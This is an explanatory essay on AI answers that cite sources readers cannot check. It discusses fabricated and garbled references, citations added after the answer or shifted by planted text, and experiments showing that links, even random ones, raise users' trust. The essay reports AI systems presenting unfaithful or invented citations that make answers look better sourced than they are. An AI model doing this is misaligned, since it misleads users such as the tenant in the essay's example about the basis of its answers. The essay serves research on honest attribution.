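# AI answers that cite sources the user cannot check

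## What a citation tells a reader who cannot open it

A citation in an AI answer may be a link, a court case, a paper, or sometimes only the name of a database. Chatbots, AI search engines and research tools for lawyers and doctors routinely include them. The convention comes from scholarship and law, where a reference lets the reader check the claim against its source. Many readers of AI answers cannot do this because the source is secret, costs money, would take a week to read, or does not exist. Even then, the citation can make the answer more believable.

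Suppose a tenant wants to sue her landlord for a $1,200 deposit and asks an AI assistant about her chances. The assistant answers that her claim will fail, "according to the Tenancy Appeals Database", and gives a case name and a year. (The tenant, database and case are invented.) The database charges for access, and she has no account.

The words "according to" raise three separate questions: whether the case exists, whether the court held what the answer attributes to it, and whether the system used the case to reach its answer or added it afterwards. A real case may hold the opposite of what the answer reports, and even one that supports the answer may have played no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany, where a model can answer "Berlin" from its training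 and then cite whichever document agrees. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal influence on it.

Four kinds of obstacle can keep the tenant from checking. First, the case may not exist, like the invented cases that some lawyers have filed in court. Second, the case may be real but behind a paywall, as other sources may be closed by secrecy or law. She cannot tell these two situations apart. Third, checking may take more time or skill than she has, for example if the judgment is free to read but runs to ninety pages on a point of procedure she cannot follow. Fourth, the source may be open, short and clear, but not what produced the answer. She can then settle whether it supports the claim, but she cannot learn from it how the system reached the answer.

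### From memory or from a search

A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, and if it has no documents to work from, it generates references the same way. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and got one that does not exist, whose authors, title and journal came partly from different real papers. He then had the model generate 100 references on computer-science topics and checked them by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched nothing. References to more frequently cited papers were more accurate, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the bibliographic record almost word for word.

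Models probably invent references less often than they garble the details of real ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, looked up references from ten models in three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% had no match under a strict test, and 9.3% to 23.8% had none under a looser one. Only 6% of the references that failed the strict test bore no resemblance to any indexed work, and most were real works with garbled details. None of the ten is a leading model of late 2026, so these rates are more useful for showing how citations go wrong than for estimating current error rates. A reader who has only a search box and the wrong title may still be unable to find the real work.

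Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does. This may explain why a model prints a doubtful reference instead of leaving a blank. Earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for initial training to make models invent references for publications that appear more than once in the training data. If both papers are right, the tendency to fabricate citations can be fixed.

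The usual way to prevent citations to nonexistent sources is retrieval. The system searches a collection, adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from those passages and mark each sentence with the number of the passage it is based on. If a marker can only point to a supplied passage, it can't point to a source that doesn't exist. Just giving a chatbot a search function is a weaker safeguard. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found rates of invalid citations from 14% to 95%, with no consistent effect from online search.

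A model can cite a retrieved passage that it did not use to produce its answer. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a source to cite, and Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design. To test a system that receives its documents first, they took Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, copied a few words of its answer into a different passage, and asked again. When the model repeated its statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was random. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and counted more strictly. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they pasted four words of that answer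 into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia and for 3% on a set drawn from the web.

These figures measure how often a baited citation moves, not the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful, though the abstracts of both papers read that way. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence that points in the same direction. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the same question with a relevant and with an irrelevant document, then swapped internal signals between the two runs to see which ones switched the citation on or off. Much depended on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, while the model's internal representation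 of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study covers only one model and one-fact questions, but it shows how the decision to cite can happen in parallel with producing the answer.

### Trust and what people do with it

Researchers who study how people react to AI advice distinguish trust, which is how credible a person finds the answer, from reliance, which is whether the person acts on it. They usually measure trust on a rating scale and reliance as agreement with the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise defines trust as a subjective perception and reliance as accepting or rejecting advice. Overreliance is agreement with a wrong answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also treats overreliance as behaviour, and notes that the relation between trust and reliance is not linear. The tenant might rate the answer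 as barely credible and still drop her claim because a lawsuit frightens her, or rate it as highly credible and still call a lawyer.

Whether a rise in trust helps users depends on how accurate the answers are. If users only half believe a tool, trusting it more helps them when it is right 95 times in 100 but harms them when it is right 40 times in 100. A rise in trust also doesn't show that the sources were good, since even randomly chosen links can produce one.

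Grading people by outcomes can count a sensible decision as a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person defers and the AI happens to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, although deferring was plainly sensible. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party had the better expected accuracy. For a reader who cannot open the source, the question is then how much just seeing a citation should have changed her estimate of the AI's accuracy.

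### How far a citation should move belief

The following numbers are illustrative. Say that an answer to a question like the tenant's is 80% likely to be right, and that citations accompany 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, because the system attaches them to nearly everything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an answer with a citation is right:

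(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 81%

She has gained about one percentage point. Now let her get into the database and read the case. Suppose a reader who opens the source finds support for 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If she finds it, the figure becomes:

(0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.72 ÷ 0.75 = 96%

The same sums in whole answers, for 1,000 of them:

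| | All answers | With a citation | Source opened, supports the answer | Source opened, does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 760 | 720 | 40 |
| Wrong | 200 | 180 | 30 | 150 |
| Share right | 80% | 81% | 96% | 21% |

Evidence supports an answer to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. For a bare citation the ratio is 95 to 90, so it adds almost nothing. For a source that the tenant has read and found to support the answer, the ratio is 90 to 15, or six to one. An official-sounding database name makes no difference unless such names are rarer with wrong answers. An unopened citation would be more informative if fewer wrong answers came with one. If only 30% did, seeing a citation would raise the probability that the answer is right from 80% to about 93%. But the tenant would have to know that rate, and she can't learn it from a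 single answer.

Reading the case takes time or money, and it is worth doing when that expense is less than the chance of catching an error multiplied by the loss the error would cause. In the table, opening the source exposes 150 wrong answers among the 940 with citations, or 16%. If wrongly giving up would lose the tenant the whole $1,200, a check is worth up to about $190 to her. A free afternoon at a law library may be worthwhile, but a $300 subscription is not. A lawyer who already has an account can do the same check in ten minutes, so whether a source is checkable depends on the reader. This rule is rough because it leaves out false alarms (the 40 right answers whose source seems not to support them, on which she might sue and lose) and requires an error rate that a newcomer to the tool does not know.

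### Judging what one cannot follow

Philosophers studied the tenant's position long before chatbots existed. In the *Charmides*, Plato considers whether a layman can tell a real doctor from an impostor, and in the 1980s John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001) is more optimistic in *Experts*. He argues that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking the expert has good ones. He lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments that rival experts put to each other, the agreement of further experts, credentials and other appraisals by people able to judge, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

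A citation looks like agreement from another expert, as when an assistant says that a claim fails and cites a court that concurs. In Goldman's account, the value of agreement depends on the same ratio as the table. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence, however many of them there are. Even a follower who agrees only some of the time adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman was writing about people, but the same reasoning applies to a citation that a system attaches as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. He also cautions that a quick, smooth reply in a debate may be a sign of mastery or of coaching, and a well-formatted reference deserves the same suspicion.

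Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people cannot predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know, so a forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things can show expertise to people who have none. A reader can similarly test an AI tool by opening the citations she has access to and counting how many hold up, but those citations may not be a fair sample. In Naser's audit, the share of references without a match was lowest, at 26.6%, in AI and language processing, where much of the literature is free online, and highest, at 50.1%, in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals. Those fields differ in other ways too, but a record built on open sources could easily make a system seem more reliable on closed ones than it is.

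Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of AI advice helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI reports that a maze has a way through. With only that report, a person must either trust the AI blindly or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, anyone can check it in seconds, even if the AI is often wrong. Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and asked whether person and AI together beat either alone. They did in the five where the explanation allowed verification. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. Five is a small number, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves once the results were out, which could have biased the sorting toward their thesis. Still, the pattern is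 hard to reconcile with the idea that any explanation is better than none.

They add a variation that is especially relevant to law. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one drawn path no longer settles it, because the reader would also need to see the paths to the other two. Similarly, a single judgment in the landlord's favour can be real and on point but overruled by a later decision. This is one way a wrong answer can be among the 30 in the table that have a supporting source.

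Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a system used the source it cites. Fok and Weld hold that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If the tenant can read the case and it supports the answer, it hardly matters that the system found the case after producing the answer. In law and medicine, where documents are complex enough that a reader may misjudge whether they support a claim, Wallat and colleagues want assurance that the system relied on what it cites. Fok and Weld seem right about the tenant's deposit, provided she can read the case. If she cannot, faithfulness would matter a good deal to her, but she cannot observe it because, as van Dort and Heuss point out, a model can produce identical text whether it took the answer from the document or from memory.

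## An experiment with random links under chatbot answers

In March 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the consultancy Deloitte paid 303 people two dollars each to ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw links under the answers, and some of those links were random, taken from searches on other people's questions. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust was higher with links than without, "a result that held true even when the citations were random". If so, an unrelated link can make people believe an answer. This is probably true of people who never look at the link, but the experiment supports it less directly than the paper's abstract suggests.

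Each participant asked ten questions on any subject. The website sent each question to GPT-4, cut the answer to three sentences, and displayed it with no link, one link or five, depending on the participant's group. It found the links by searching Google for the finished answer and taking the top results. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw links, the site replaced these with links from earlier participants' questions. Even the links the researchers call valid played no part in producing the answers, and the paper describes no check that the linked pages supported the answers.

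Each link appeared as a small numeral, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it. After reading the answer, they rated their trust on a slider from 1 (lowest) to 10.

### The comparison behind the headline

Answers without links scored 7.73 on average, answers with one link 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. Both gains over no links are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large, but the difference between one link and five is not significant. Ding and colleagues had expected answers with five links to score higher than those with one and suggest that extra links bring diminishing returns, though averages above 8 also left limited room for higher scores.

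These averages mix valid and random links. To separate their effects, the researchers ran a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant, such as age, education and politics. Having a link added 0.394 points, and having a random one took away 0.268.

| Answers compared | Difference in trust, in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| One link against none | +0.37 | Yes |
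| Five links against none | +0.44 | Yes |
| Five links against one | +0.07 | No |
| Valid links against none | +0.39 | Yes |
| Random links against valid links | −0.27 | Yes |
| Random links against none | +0.13 | Not tested |
| Random links that the participant checked, against none | −0.18 | No |

Testing the headline claim requires comparing random links with no links. Adding the two regression coefficients gives a difference of +0.13, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether that sum differs from zero. The plain averages suggest a larger difference, around +0.26, if random links scored 0.27 below valid ones, and the published tables do not explain the discrepancy. The only direct test covers answers whose random link the participant had checked. These averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without links, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 38% of the time.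 The claim therefore rests on comparing all answers that had links with all that had none, and more than half of the participants with links had valid ones.

The gap in ratings between random and valid links is hard to attribute to the links themselves, because participants looked at an address under only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links (9.8%). Under the rest, random and valid links looked exactly the same. For the checked answers alone to produce the 0.268-point gap, each checked random link would have had to lower the rating by nearly three points, and an average of 7.55 is much too high for that. Finding a random link did not seem to make people more suspicious later either, since Ding and colleagues saw no significant change between participants' ratings before and after a check. The 87 people with random links probably just happened to be slightly less generous raters than the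 other 110.

The significance tests may not guard against chance differences between groups. The analysis commands in the supplement treat all the ratings as independent, but each person gave ten, and someone who rates generously tends to do so all ten times. Ten ratings from one person therefore contain less information than ten ratings from ten people, and treating them as independent makes chance differences more likely to appear statistically significant.

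It seems safer to conclude only that a numeral that looked like a reference raised ratings by about 0.4 points among people who mostly did not check the link. Whether the link was random could not matter to those who did not check it, and there is no evidence that a random link raised ratings among the few who did. Answers with links also took slightly longer to appear because of the Google search, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that delay from the effect of the links.

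### Checking and doubt

Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant hovered over a numeral, whether or not the participant then read the page. By this measure, 83 of the 197 people shown links checked at least once: 59 of the 101 who saw five links and 24 of the 96 who saw one. Fewer people may have checked deliberately, since it is easier to hover over a numeral by accident when there are five in a row. Men, liberals and city dwellers checked more than others.

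The abstract also reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", but participants chose when to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Someone who doubts an answer has more reason to check it and would have given it a low rating anyway. Ding and colleagues predicted this pattern from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, and their regression uses the ratings to predict the checks. A hard question could also lead to both a low rating and a check. To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to decide at random who checks, for example by requiring a randomly chosen half of the participants to open the links.

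The experiment measured trust with a single self-reported number, which does not show whether anyone would have acted on the answers. Because nobody graded the answers for accuracy, it is also unclear whether the extra 0.4 points of trust helped or harmed the participants. Finding out would take an experiment that measures reliance on right and wrong answers separately. Participants chose their own questions, which made the task realistic, but many could have known the answers already. Trust was 0.37 points higher for factual questions than for others and 0.31 points higher for political ones. Ding and colleagues attribute the political result partly to people asking questions whose answers they expected to agree with.

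The experiment did not measure accuracy, but its design shows that a participant who saw a link's numeral but not its address learned nothing about whether the answer was correct. Participants were randomly assigned to see links or not, and those in the groups with links saw them under every answer. Right and wrong answers therefore came with links equally often.

### A larger experiment in the same month

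A week later, Li and Aral at MIT began a much bigger study, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). They recruited 4,927 US adults and showed them answers from Google's AI search to nine fixed questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable links, and another group of 814 saw the same text without links. Both groups knew that an AI had written it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for bias. They had registered their design and analysis in advance.

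Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. The increase in trust confirms the direction of the main result in Ding and colleagues' smaller study, but it was about 1.5% of the length of the scale, compared with more than 4% in theirs. Highlighting uncertain passages in colour had a larger effect than links, lowering trust by 0.157 points.

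Li and Aral's results also offer a way to judge how much repeated ratings from the same people can exaggerate statistical significance. In their main regression, the effect of links on trust is more than four standard errors from zero, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But when they randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times, differences as large as the real one appeared in 3% of shuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Both figures are below the usual 5% threshold, but the result for trust is much closer to it than the regression implied. If the standard errors in the smaller study are too small by a similar factor, roughly two, its main effect would still be barely significant, but the gap between random and valid links would not be.

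Li and Aral's abstract is as bold about bad links as the smaller study's, reporting that links increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". The treatment was milder than this suggests. For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral prepared a second version of the answer with one of its links replaced. The replacement was broken or invalid in five of these answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the group with links saw some altered answers and some originals.

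One bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which is not significant. For the irrelevant links, which most resemble the random ones in the smaller experiment, the estimate was −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066. This is too imprecise to be informative, since an irrelevant link could plausibly cancel the whole 0.091-point gain or double it. Li and Aral's data thus suggest that people do not notice one broken link among several, but cannot show that people would trust an answer with only irrelevant links as much as one with good links.

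Participants paid some attention to the links. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had links, and made about a third of a click more. The click count includes clicks on the rating form, so it can't be used to tell how many people opened a source. Li and Aral guessed that people would be most alert on the first question, where they spent the most time, but participants whose first answer had a bad link trusted it no less than other participants trusted theirs.

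Li and Aral left two questions out of the test of bad links because Google's original answers to them were already wrong. One answer, about government policy to fight inflation, included measures against deflation, such as higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People who saw this answer with its links trusted it significantly more than people who saw it without them. The other answer, about vaccines, gave too narrow an age range for a booster, contradicting the article it cited. The links had no significant effect on trust in that answer. One case out of two is thin evidence, but it is the closest either experiment comes to showing that links increase trust in a wrong answer.

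Both experiments date from early 2024, when AI search was new to many people. More recently, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,151 people with answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some answers showed sources or some sign of the AI's confidence, and others showed neither. These indicators had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers with or without the indicators. So the effect of citations on trust still looks small, and it seems to matter mainly to someone who never finds out whether the answer was correct, such as a tenant who drops her claim on a chatbot's advice.

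### Explanations without content

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people respond to the form of a justification. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she wanted only five copies, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

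Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on software. They gave 30 people in Germany a mock nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got "placebic" ones, which are worded like reasons but have hardly any content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On most questions about trust, the typical rating was higher in both groups with explanations than in the group without. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

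Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were small. A difference as large as four out of ten against none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic version also had some content, because it included a promise that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation". All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise, even though the reason given for it was poor.

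Other evidence, however, suggests that adding something that looks like an explanation is not enough to raise trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations of its decisions. Those who got explanations that made little sense to a human underestimated the classifier's accuracy. Li and Aral had a group read Google's general description of how AI search works, including its claim to reduce errors by drawing on high-quality web results. On average, this had no effect on trust.

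The results may differ because the poor explanations were easier to notice in one study than in the other. Nourani and colleagues' participants could see the weak explanations directly, whereas people had to hover over a numeral to discover that a link was irrelevant. This would also fit the finding that random links did no better than no links when people checked them, although few people checked and those who did were not a random sample.

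### Endorsement or the chance to check

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of links. The first is that people take a link as a sign that somebody else has published the same thing, which makes the answer seem more likely to be right. They connect this to social proof, the tendency to follow what others do or approve of. The second is that people trust an answer more when a link lets them check it, even if they do not. They treat the two explanations as compatible, but the explanations lead to different predictions, most clearly for sources that a reader cannot open.

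The idea that people value the chance to check is plausible. Someone who invents a story has a reason to withhold anything that could expose it, so a reference others can check can be a sign of honesty. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people said they valued sources because they could judge the evidence for themselves, though they also mentioned the effort this took. The lack of a difference between one link and five also fits this idea, since one link is enough to make an answer checkable. If people treated links as endorsements, five should impress them more than one.

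*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) gives some support to the same conclusion. Participants chose the more trustworthy of two AI answers, first without explanations and then with them. Naming the sources increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. When the question was subjective, people largely ignored the sources. Answers about matters of taste contain little to check, but a source could still serve as an endorsement, much as a restaurant review does.

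This explanation is harder to reconcile with people's behavior, since they didn't click any links under nine answers in ten. A chatbot that attaches links automatically also risks nothing by doing so, so its openness isn't a sign of honesty as it might be in a person. And if people trust an answer because they could check it, they should trust it more when checking is easier. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that splits an answer to a scholarly question into separate claims and links each to evidence in the source documents. People trusted the AI significantly less with this interface than with ordinary citations, although they relied on its answers just as much. The extra detail may have exposed weak claims, in which case lower trust was sensible. Still, the result suggests that people can feel more secure with a link they could follow than with the evidence in front of them.

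In the experiment with random links, participants who did not hover could not know who was endorsing the answer, since a numeral looks the same for a medical journal and a gossip site. At most they could assume that some source agreed, which is a weak kind of endorsement. It is close to the placebic explanations, where people respond mostly to the form of a reason. Li and Aral similarly call the effect of bad links a "veneer of rigor". They also found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree. This would be expected if some readers take the form of a reference at face value, though other explanations are possible. People who vote on which of two chatbot answers is better also favour answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones.

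On balance, this weak form of endorsement explains more of the evidence, though none of these studies was designed to compare the two explanations. A direct test would show participants the same answer with either a named source they know they cannot open or an unnamed source they can. If endorsement matters most, the closed source should raise trust about as much as the open one, or more if its name sounds official. If people value the chance to check, the closed source should raise trust very little. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral ran such a test, because all their citations were links to web pages. It is therefore still a guess that "according to the Tenancy Appeals Database" would reassure a tenant without an account as much as a link she could click.

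## An experiment with real, clickable sources

Researchers who put links under AI answers have mostly measured trust, without comparing right answers with wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave people right and wrong answers, with and without real sources, and recorded whether people followed the answers. People who saw sources agreed less often with wrong answers and somewhat more often with right ones. They also felt more confident after wrong answers than people who saw no sources, and most never opened a source.

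Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, then tried the same questions again after seeing examples of follow-up prompts, including a request for sources. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 first attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong responses. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly above the 5.97 for right answers they agreed with.

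ChatGPT usually gave no sources unless someone asked. Over both rounds, participants got sources in 47 cases and checked them in 30. Checking seems to have helped. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In one puzzle, participants had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and a participant who at first accepted its answer found the error by checking the sources. In four of the 30 cases, though, participants checked the sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

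Two participants also took sources as a sign of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. One thought a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". This may not be true, as Wallat and colleagues showed with their altered passages.

### Less agreement with wrong answers

Sixteen people are too few to measure an effect, so in August 2024 Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 US adults, whose design and analysis they had registered in advance. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each. Four of its answers were right and four were wrong. In each group of four, one answer had no explanation or links, one had only an explanation, one had only three links, and one had both. Participants did not know how often Theta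 was right and got no feedback. They could open the links, but Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the web themselves.

Kim and colleagues took questions from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts and kept only the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links. Every link led to a real page about the question, and the pages tended to be accurate, although Kim and colleagues could not check every statement.

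In the table, agreement is the percentage of participants whose final answer matched Theta's. The other rows are average ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| | Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in own final answer | Right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
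| | Wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| "Good justification" | Right | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| | Wrong | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Taken separately, the drop has stronger evidence behind it than the rise. By a rough calculation from the percentages, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the drop about once in 200 experiments, and one as large as the rise about once in 11.

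People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed.

Explanations raised agreement with Theta whether its answer was right or wrong. Most chatbots explain their answers, so comparing explanations with and without sources comes closest to everyday use. Adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 5.9 points and raised agreement with right ones by 1.7. Sources had larger effects when there was no explanation, though chance could account for the difference.

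Whether sources work better alone or with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants who saw only sources gave the right answer 52.6% of the time, against 51.5% with both and 44.5% with neither. Someone who copied Theta every time would have scored 50%. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would score 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. At that accuracy, they would make more mistakes by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. But people might well react differently to a more accurate assistant, and Kim and colleagues note that the best systems of 2024 were far more accurate than Theta.

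Sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. After a wrong answer with no explanation, average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without them. Some of this increase could be justified, because participants were rating their own final answer, and 31.8% of those who saw sources had correctly rejected Theta's. But if those who accepted the wrong answer had stayed at 4.92, those who rejected it would have needed to average about 6.5 to produce the increase, so sources probably made some people more confident in a wrong answer. People also thought the wrong answer was better justified when it had sources, and fewer of them wanted to ask a follow-up question (47.1% with sources, 65.3% without).

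### Why these sources could expose an error

The higher ratings fit the earlier finding that links raise trust among people who mostly do not open them. The drop in agreement with wrong answers probably depended on what the links led to. A random link leads to a page about some other question, which can't show that an answer is wrong. Theta's links led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a participant who opened one could discover that Theta was mistaken. In comments afterwards, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources conflicted with it. One wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." Sources also made people spend longer on a question, especially when Theta was wrong, as one would expect if some of them had found a contradiction.

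Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent wrong answers). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Because there were only three, something else about those questions may explain part of the gap in agreement.

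*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar result for a chatbot that analyses data such as visitors' clicks on a website. Users could hover over a claim to see how the chatbot had derived it. In two online experiments, these citations tended to make people rate correct claims as more accurate, and lowered their ratings of wrong claims when the interface also highlighted the inconsistency.

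If the answer given to the tenant is wrong, a citation to a database she can't access could still make it look well justified, and she can't open the source to find the contradiction. Kim and colleagues expect that fake or broken sources would not help people either, and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

### The people who clicked

Most people did not look for contradictions. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Those 45 account for more than half of the 318 occasions when someone clicked on a source.

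When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants decided for themselves when to check, so these comparisons don't show how much clicking helped. Careful people may click more and also answer better without clicking. Clickers rated the justification of wrong answers lower than non-clickers did (4.08 against 4.87). This could be because of what they read, but they could just as easily have clicked because they already found the justification weak.

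Because sources were assigned at random, it is possible to check roughly whether the links helped only when people opened them. With and without explanations combined, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time when Theta was wrong and gave no sources, and about 27% of the time when it was wrong and gave some. If the links helped only on the quarter of occasions when somebody opened them, the people who clicked would have to have been right only about 5% of the time without links to account for the whole difference. That seems too low for people careful enough to check, so the links may also have helped some who never opened them, perhaps because Theta showed full web addresses, which can hint at what a page says. But the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the result.

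Participants often accepted a wrong answer even after opening a source. In the illustrative table for the tenant, reading the source was assumed to expose 150 of 180 wrong answers. In the experiment, participants clicked a source on 154 occasions when Theta was wrong, and rejected its answer on only about 57 of them. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues chose the three links at random from the five to ten that Perplexity supplied, so the linked pages did not necessarily settle the question. People who clicked also spent only about two minutes on each question, which left little time to find the relevant sentence on an unfamiliar page.

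### Sources in a screenshot

Participants in the large experiment by Warren and colleagues could not open any sources. They looked at a still image of a chatbot conversation on a phone for at least 30 seconds and then rated it. When the answer had sources, they appeared as icons, and one group also saw a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Half of the versions contained an error, such as giving the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

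The sources were only icons in a picture, so the participants were in much the same position as the tenant with her closed database. They trusted answers with these icons slightly more than answers with a percentage for the AI's confidence, but Warren and colleagues report no significant difference between answers with sources and answers with no indicator. Participants could also hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63 on a five-point scale. However, they may have assumed that the icons would open on a real phone, and they had no decision to make that would have given them a reason to pay closer attention.

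Warren and colleagues used still images, so they could not measure which displays make people check more. Their evidence about checking is self-reported. In their survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month, about 95% said they verify its answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. They also interviewed eight people, all under 30, who tended to prefer dropdown lists of sources to pop-ups and wanted to see the relevant excerpt. Several had come across links that were fake or did not open.

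In an experiment reported in *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants used a chatbot for a writing task, with its sources shown in one of four ways: on cards that appeared when they hovered, in a collapsible list, in a footer, or in a sidebar. The layout changed how people browsed the citations but not how often they opened the full text, which they did less than once per round in every group.

### Checking in everyday use

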